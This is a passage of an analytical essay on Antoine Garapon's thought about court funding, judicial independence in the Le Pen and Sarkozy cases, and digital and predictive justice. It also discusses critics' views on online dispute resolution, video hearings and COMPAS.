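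He put the case more bluntly in May 2011, in the magazine of the Mission de recherche droit et justice, which later merged with his institute. The issue's editorial, Marc Domingo's *Droit et économie*, welcomed the economic analysis of law, arguing that rules cost money and lawyers should know how much. Garapon's column starts from a point economists would accept, that public money is limited and the demand for justice is not, so no budget will ever be enough. He objects to how the state distributes the money, because it has made measured performance its only policy for the courts and so avoids saying what they are for.

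Garapon writes that parliament behaves as if cutting costs were a strategy, which companies know it is not. Parliament votes for new safeguards for people in police custody or compulsory psychiatric care without creating the posts to run them, and it adopts some policies that fill the prisons and others that empty them. When politicians will not choose, the choice falls to judges, who have to deal with contradictory orders, and to people with claims, who settle for less or give up their rights.

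Garapon would keep performance targets, but he suggests giving each case a number of stars for difficulty, so that a judge who spends longer on a hard file does not look slow. He notes that Lord Woolf's report on the English civil courts had followed a similar idea, with separate tracks for quick, long and exceptional cases. But he would also award stars for public and media attention, which contradicts his statement in the essay on prudence that people expect a judge to give equal attention to every case. Under his scheme, a minister's fraud trial could get more of a judge's time than an equally complicated fraud trial of an unknown person.

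Garapon had also encountered a cruder version of the view that courts are only a tool. He told Fontainha and Correa that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a security lobby made up mainly of police tried to have the IHEJ closed. The lobby held that justice was a branch of security and needed no independent thinking. He says the institute survived because senior judges, including Sauvé, supported it.

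### The Le Pen and Sarkozy convictions

In 2025 French courts convicted Marine Le Pen, the far-right leader, of misusing European Parliament funds, and Nicolas Sarkozy, the former president, of conspiracy over Libyan money for his 2007 campaign. Tassel-Maurizi and Febvre-Issaly (2025), in *When Justice Confronts Power*, stress the political consequences, since Le Pen was a candidate for the next presidential election. According to I-CONnect's *We Ask Judges to Punish Politicians. Then We Accuse Them of Governing*, her sentence has since changed to three years in prison, two of them suspended, and a 45-month ban on standing for office, with 30 months suspended, so she can still run. She has appealed to the Cour de cassation, which will probably rule in January or February 2027, before the vote.

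Garapon (2025) sides with the judges in *Taking justice seriously*, published in *Esprit* that December. He writes that the convictions show judges now have the independence and competence to do their job. He worries about the comments that followed, in which he sees a loss of any sense of the public interest.

In 1996 Garapon saw the same kind of trial as a symptom of trouble, and now he sees it as evidence that one institution works. In both cases he blames political life rather than the courts, and a judge who applies parliament's own anti-corruption laws to a powerful politician is doing what he asked of a guardian of promises. But he now thinks more highly of judges, and his worry about the public has changed from people expecting too much of the courts in the 1990s to many of them refusing to accept a verdict in 2025.

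Others now use his earlier diagnosis to defend judges. La Grande Conversation's *Justice pour les juges* (2026) replies to the charge that judges usurp the will of the people. It points out that judges act only when a citizen or a prosecutor brings them a case, and cites Garapon on the public's wish for an authority to say what is good and what is evil. That wish alarmed him in 1996 because he thought no court could satisfy it.

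The defence is partly sound, because judges did not invent the charges against Le Pen or the penalty of ineligibility, but it does not remove the worry. A ban on standing for office limits whom voters can choose, and someone who cares about the public interest can be uneasy about that. Parliament wrote the penalty into law, but a court decides how long the ban lasts and how much of it to suspend, and in Le Pen's case those decisions determined whether she could run.

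## How he came to digital justice, and the dispute over his argument

### From globalisation to software

Garapon has explained why he wrote about computing with Jean Lassègue, but has said less about what drew him to the subject. In *Ti faresti giudicare da un algoritmo?*, an interview for an Italian law review, Fronza and Caruso (2018) asked him about the partnership, and he said he wanted to approach digital technology through the philosophy of knowledge rather than by measuring how well it performs. Lassègue had written a thesis on Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out what a computer can do before anyone had built one. Lassègue had also written a book on Ernst Cassirer, who saw language, myth and science as "symbolic forms", different ways of giving the world meaning. Garapon and Lassègue thought that digital technology would upset the existing forms, including law.

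Garapon's publications suggest that his route to digital justice began with globalisation. In 2013 he and Pierre Servan-Schreiber, a business lawyer, published *Deals de justice*, on the settlements that American agencies reach with foreign companies. Garapon later wrote that companies sign because exclusion from the American market would put them out of business. These settlements gave him an example of law that doesn't need a trial or a territory.

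By then the IHEJ was already working on technology in the courts. Its partnership with the Cyberjustice Laboratory in Montreal goes back almost fifteen years, according to the foreword to Sontag Koenig's *Impact du numérique sur la justice* (2024), a survey for the institute's successor. Harold Épineuse, Garapon's colleague, wrote the Council of Europe's 2016 guidelines on bringing technology into courts. That same year Garapon led a report on the symbolism of the new Paris courthouse, according to Stéphane de La Rosa's preface to Benisty's *Varia autour de Justice digitale* (2021). Fronza's English review, *Justice Digitale* (2019), cites an article on predictive justice that Garapon published in January 2017. In less than a year, then, he went from the design of a courthouse to software that might replace it, and both subjects relate to his earlier one, the ritual of the trial.

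In May 2018, a month after *Justice digitale* came out, Garapon combined globalisation and computing in one theory in *Le devenir systémique du droit*. He contrasts a legal order with a system. In a legal order, law draws its force from sources outside itself, namely a society's customs, a state that governs a territory, and an idea of justice higher than any statute. A system only organises relations between its parts and keeps them in balance. It needs no territory, so it can connect people who share neither a country nor a set of beliefs. It steers them by changing what each can gain or lose, and whatever works efficiently counts as just. The judge, who stands outside a dispute, loses influence to arbitrators, company lawyers and other third parties who belong to the system.

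In eight pages, Garapon covers subjects including divorce by consent, guilty pleas, World Bank blacklists and the blockchain. He ends by calling the market and digital technology forms of regulation "without language", but mediation, which he counts as part of the same movement, consists almost entirely of talk. He also told Fronza and Caruso that globalisation and computing affect judges in opposite ways. Globalisation needed coordination, he said, and judges around the world supplied it, while computers make judges look slow.

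The article he wrote with Épineuse that September, *Les défis d'une justice à l'ère numérique de « stade 3 »* (Épineuse and Garapon, 2018), is far more practical. It describes three stages. Digital technology was first an industry with its own specialised law. Then it became a way to move information through the courts faster. Épineuse and Garapon say that a report by the Institut Montaigne, a think tank, took this idea to its limit by imagining a justice system "digital by default". In the third stage, engineers offer to do the legal reasoning themselves, and people begin to doubt that human beings, with their biases, make the best judges.

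Épineuse and Garapon want the justice ministry to accredit legal start-ups, and suggest a "commissioner for algorithms" who would inspect software as an auditor inspects accounts. They would ban some correlations, and they question whether companies should be free to link a judge's personality to a case. (In March 2019 parliament made it a crime to use published decisions to profile individual judges.) They also worry that the ministry, which has to publish its decisions free of charge, could end up buying them back from the firms that process them. Finally, they would reserve some cases for human beings, including guardianship and anything involving minors. This would keep machines out of the branch of justice where Garapon had worked, which was also the least ceremonial.

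### The argument of *Justice digitale*

Garapon and Lassègue start from the claim that computing is a new kind of writing, and they call its arrival a graphic revolution. People can understand the letters on a printed page at once and read them aloud, but the zeros and ones in a computer stand for no sound, were not meant for people to read, and have no meaning until a program processes them. Della Morte (2018), reviewing the book in *L'algoritmo in tribunale*, considers this the most original part of the book and also the hardest to read. Garapon and Lassègue trace this revolution to the late nineteenth century, when mathematicians stopped trusting geometry, and the ordinary sense of space behind it, as a foundation for their subject.

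They then argue that this writing replaces interpretation with calculation. A program, they say, needs terms with only one meaning. In ordinary language, "Rome" can mean a place on the map, the capital of Italy, the Vatican or the Catholic Church, and a reader works out which from the context. Judges use the same skill when they decide whether a child is in "danger". Predictive software instead looks for correlations between the features of past cases and their outcomes. Garapon told Fronza and Caruso that these correlations can become binding in practice even when they don't correspond to the law. For example, if courts have usually awarded a certain sum, that sum can become the rule without anyone asking whether it was right.

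Garapon and Lassègue argue that digital justice also changes the trial. A traditional trial brings everyone into one room, at one time, to settle one matter, which they compare to the three unities of classical theatre. Everyone hears the same words and silences. An algorithm needs no room and no order of speech. In their terms, an "algebraic third" replaces the judge, who was a "symbolic third". They think this only replaces one myth with another, because people now find it easier to believe a calculation than an interpretation.

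Predictive justice is the use that Garapon and Lassègue discuss most. A French start-up proposed to tell judges how a hundred of their colleagues would decide a given case. Garapon fears that a judge who learns that seventy would rule one way will follow them like a sheep and feel less responsible for the result, though he adds that the figure might also give a judge the courage to dissent. They also object that a tiny change in circumstances can alter an outcome unpredictably, so it is a mistake to assume that the future will repeat the past.

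A blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep without a central registrar, raises a different problem. A "smart contract" stored on one runs automatically once its conditions are met. Garapon and Lassègue hold that the value of a rule depends on someone being able to suspend it, for the public interest or for fundamental rights. A judge has no good moment to suspend a contract that runs by itself.

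An invented example helps explain online dispute resolution. A landlord keeps a tenant's deposit of 900 euros and says she ruined a wall. In court, she sits a few metres away from him and tells the judge that the wall was damp when she moved in. The judge asks why the inventory doesn't mention it. She answers that the landlord promised to repair it and asked her not to write it down, and he has to respond to that in front of her. The judge believes one of them and gives reasons in public.

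On a platform, she fills in a form at home, picks "damage to walls" from a menu and uploads two photographs. The software compares her claim with thousands of others and proposes that she get 540 euros back. Both sides accept, and she receives the money within a week.

Épineuse and Garapon acknowledge that digital tools could give people a practical remedy that courts, with all their formalities, fail to provide. Many tenants would never sue over 900 euros. But by the reasoning of *Justice digitale*, this tenant has lost the chance to say something the menu did not list, and to make the landlord answer it before a third person. Nobody has decided whether he broke a promise, and Épineuse and Garapon think the state owes people a public statement about what an act means, as well as a solution. The proposed sum may also reflect what earlier tenants settled for because they were tired of arguing.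 Even so, the two men would probably leave this case to the platform, since they suggest that courts save their time for cases with real symbolic weight and treat the others more technically.

### The books of 2021 and 2026

Garapon and Lassègue (2021), in *Le numérique contre le politique*, shift the argument from writing to space. They distinguish space, which a surveyor can measure, from spatiality, which is how people together make space somewhere to live. Their example, borrowed from the sociologist Georg Simmel, is a door, which cuts a house off from the world but also lets its owner step out. They argue that traditional law rests on places that people have marked out in this way. Computing follows its own rules, which don't depend on place, and it weakens the attachment to place that legal institutions need. They call this despatialisation.

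They admit that lawyers may feel the book strays from their work. Much of it concerns technology companies, political platforms such as Italy's Five Star Movement, social networks and information warfare. One chapter returns to the courts to discuss video hearings, which Garapon also wrote about that year in an Italian book. Reviewing that book in *La despazializzazione della giustizia*, Cappiello describes a screen on which judge, lawyer and accused appear in boxes of the same size, and an advocate who can no longer adjust a speech to the listeners' faces. Cappiello would accept some remote hearings if courts develop what Garapon calls a new ethics of the trial.

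*Digital Justice* (2026) presents the argument in English. Cambridge University Press scheduled it for October 2026, but booksellers' notices do not confirm that it appeared on time. Its chapter titles combine topics from the two French books. The graphic revolution and the "myth of delegation to machines" come from the 2018 book, and the conflict between spatial and non-spatial legality comes from the 2021 book. The subtitle now includes impartiality, one chapter revisits natural law, and the last part is about improving people's ability to produce human justice. According to the publisher's description, Garapon and Lassègue also consider how automated systems could be integrated into the social space in which law operates. That sounds more conciliatory than the 2021 title, which set digital technology against politics.

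### Is computing a break?

In November 2018 lawyers and computer scientists met at the university in Créteil to discuss *Justice digitale* with its authors. Samuel Benisty, who edited the resulting volume, admires their writing on legal institutions but has reservations about their idea of a graphic revolution.

Garapon and Lassègue don't always describe the digital revolution as a break. De La Rosa says that Lassègue sees computing as one stage in the history of writing. In *L'Intelligence artificielle, technologie de la vision numérique du monde*, Lassègue (2019) argues that AI aims to confirm an alphabetic and numerical view of the world, which makes AI sound like a continuation of the alphabet rather than a rival to it. Garapon wrote in May 2018 that a world was ending, but the same year he told Fronza and Caruso to treat the digital revolution as a continuation of the adventure of modernity.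 People had got used to clocks and trains, he said, and now had to "civilise" computers.

These views are compatible, since a new stage in an old history can still do a lot of damage. But if so, the evidence for a rupture in law has to come from what happens in courts, not from a theory of writing. Some of the change is older than computers. In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge whom Garapon quotes, defined law as a prediction of what courts will do.

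Language models have since weakened the argument about ambiguity. They process only numbers, yet they easily tell the senses of "Rome" apart from the context. Garapon and Lassègue could reply that the machine still doesn't understand what it writes. That may be true, but it is a different objection from the one they made in 2018, that digital writing has to give each term a single meaning.

### Does a fair decision need a courtroom?

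Video hearings in France began as a way to deal with distance. Sontag Koenig traces them to the overseas territories, where a hearing could involve people on two sides of an ocean. A 2007 reform led to the closure of many local courts, and from that year civil judges could hold hearings by video link if every party agreed. The state had already taken away some people's access to the nearby courtroom that Garapon wants to protect, and for them a video hearing may be better than a long journey or no hearing at all.

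But video then spread to every phase of criminal procedure within ten years, and the pandemic made it routine for a while. Sontag Koenig sees a growing conflict between efficient management and fundamental rights, and notes that some people do not know how to use digital services. No theory of ritual can explain how litigants find their way through these services. Damiens and Mauclair (2022) studied this in *Le parcours usager des justiciables face aux aspects numériques des procédures judiciaires*, with support from the IHEJ's successor.

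Senior judges have been more welcoming of digital justice than Garapon. Lacabarats, a retired president of a chamber of the Cour de cassation, agrees in *Legal proceedings and citizens' trust of the system of justice* (2021) that technology can call fair-hearing principles into question, but thinks it may also be an opportunity that the courts should readily take. Nacer's *Un juge britannique veut confier des affaires civiles à l'IA* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, thinks AI could resolve many civil cases. Vos thinks the remaining question is how far to go.

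A ceremony may well help people accept a decision, but its absence does not make the decision unfair. Garapon concedes that the courtroom can put the accused at a disadvantage.

### Can software be impartial?

Benisty notes that computer scientists tend to see a judgment as a computation that takes in evidence and law and produces a decision. On that view, a machine should do better than a tired or prejudiced judge. Garapon and Lassègue deny that the decision with the fewest human biases is always the most just, and they defend the judge's freedom to depart from a rule. Benisty thinks they put too much weight on that freedom. Judges in continental Europe mainly apply general rules, Benisty argues, and a judge who sets them aside for vague rights or an elastic public interest could subject politics to the whims of a few people. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the idea of the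 judge as guardian of promises. But Benisty agrees with Garapon and Lassègue that law applied with no room for interpretation would contain the seed of totalitarianism.

The best-known test case is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics found that it reproduced racial prejudice. Cappiello blames the data, which came from a period when courts convicted more black defendants of reoffending. Garapon also looks at the design. He says the engineers had to choose between methods and could have chosen differently, so the score isn't the only scientific answer. He is right, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot indicate the same risk for both groups and also produce the same rate of false alarms in each. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, which is a political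 choice.

Cappiello adds that a defendant can appeal against a judge's biased decision but perhaps not against one by COMPAS. This overstates the program's role, because COMPAS supplies a score and a judge passes the sentence. Garapon cites the Stanford researcher Angèle Christin, who found that judges hardly use the software even where they are supposed to. Her finding also counts against his fear that judges will follow the figures like sheep. In *Le travail des juges et les algorithmes de traitement de la jurisprudence*, Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019) likewise studied judges' work in France during a test of predictive software.

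*An artificial intelligence for Justice?* argues that the danger may lie less in judges' habits than in what the public comes to trust. It qualifies the fear that AI will undo justice as an institution, but says that faith in algorithmic expertise could change people's idea of political authority.

Chatbots make it easier to challenge administrative decisions, and the resulting cases threaten to overwhelm French courts, according to Atlantico's *Liberté, égalité ChatGPT* (2026). The 2018 book did not foresee this problem, because it came out before chatbots could write legal arguments on request. French law still forbids a court to base a judgment of someone's behaviour on automated profiling, but longer waits will make people more tempted to settle disputes on a platform. Garapon warned in 2018 that governments were using the slowness of the courts to push people towards other ways of settling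 disputes.
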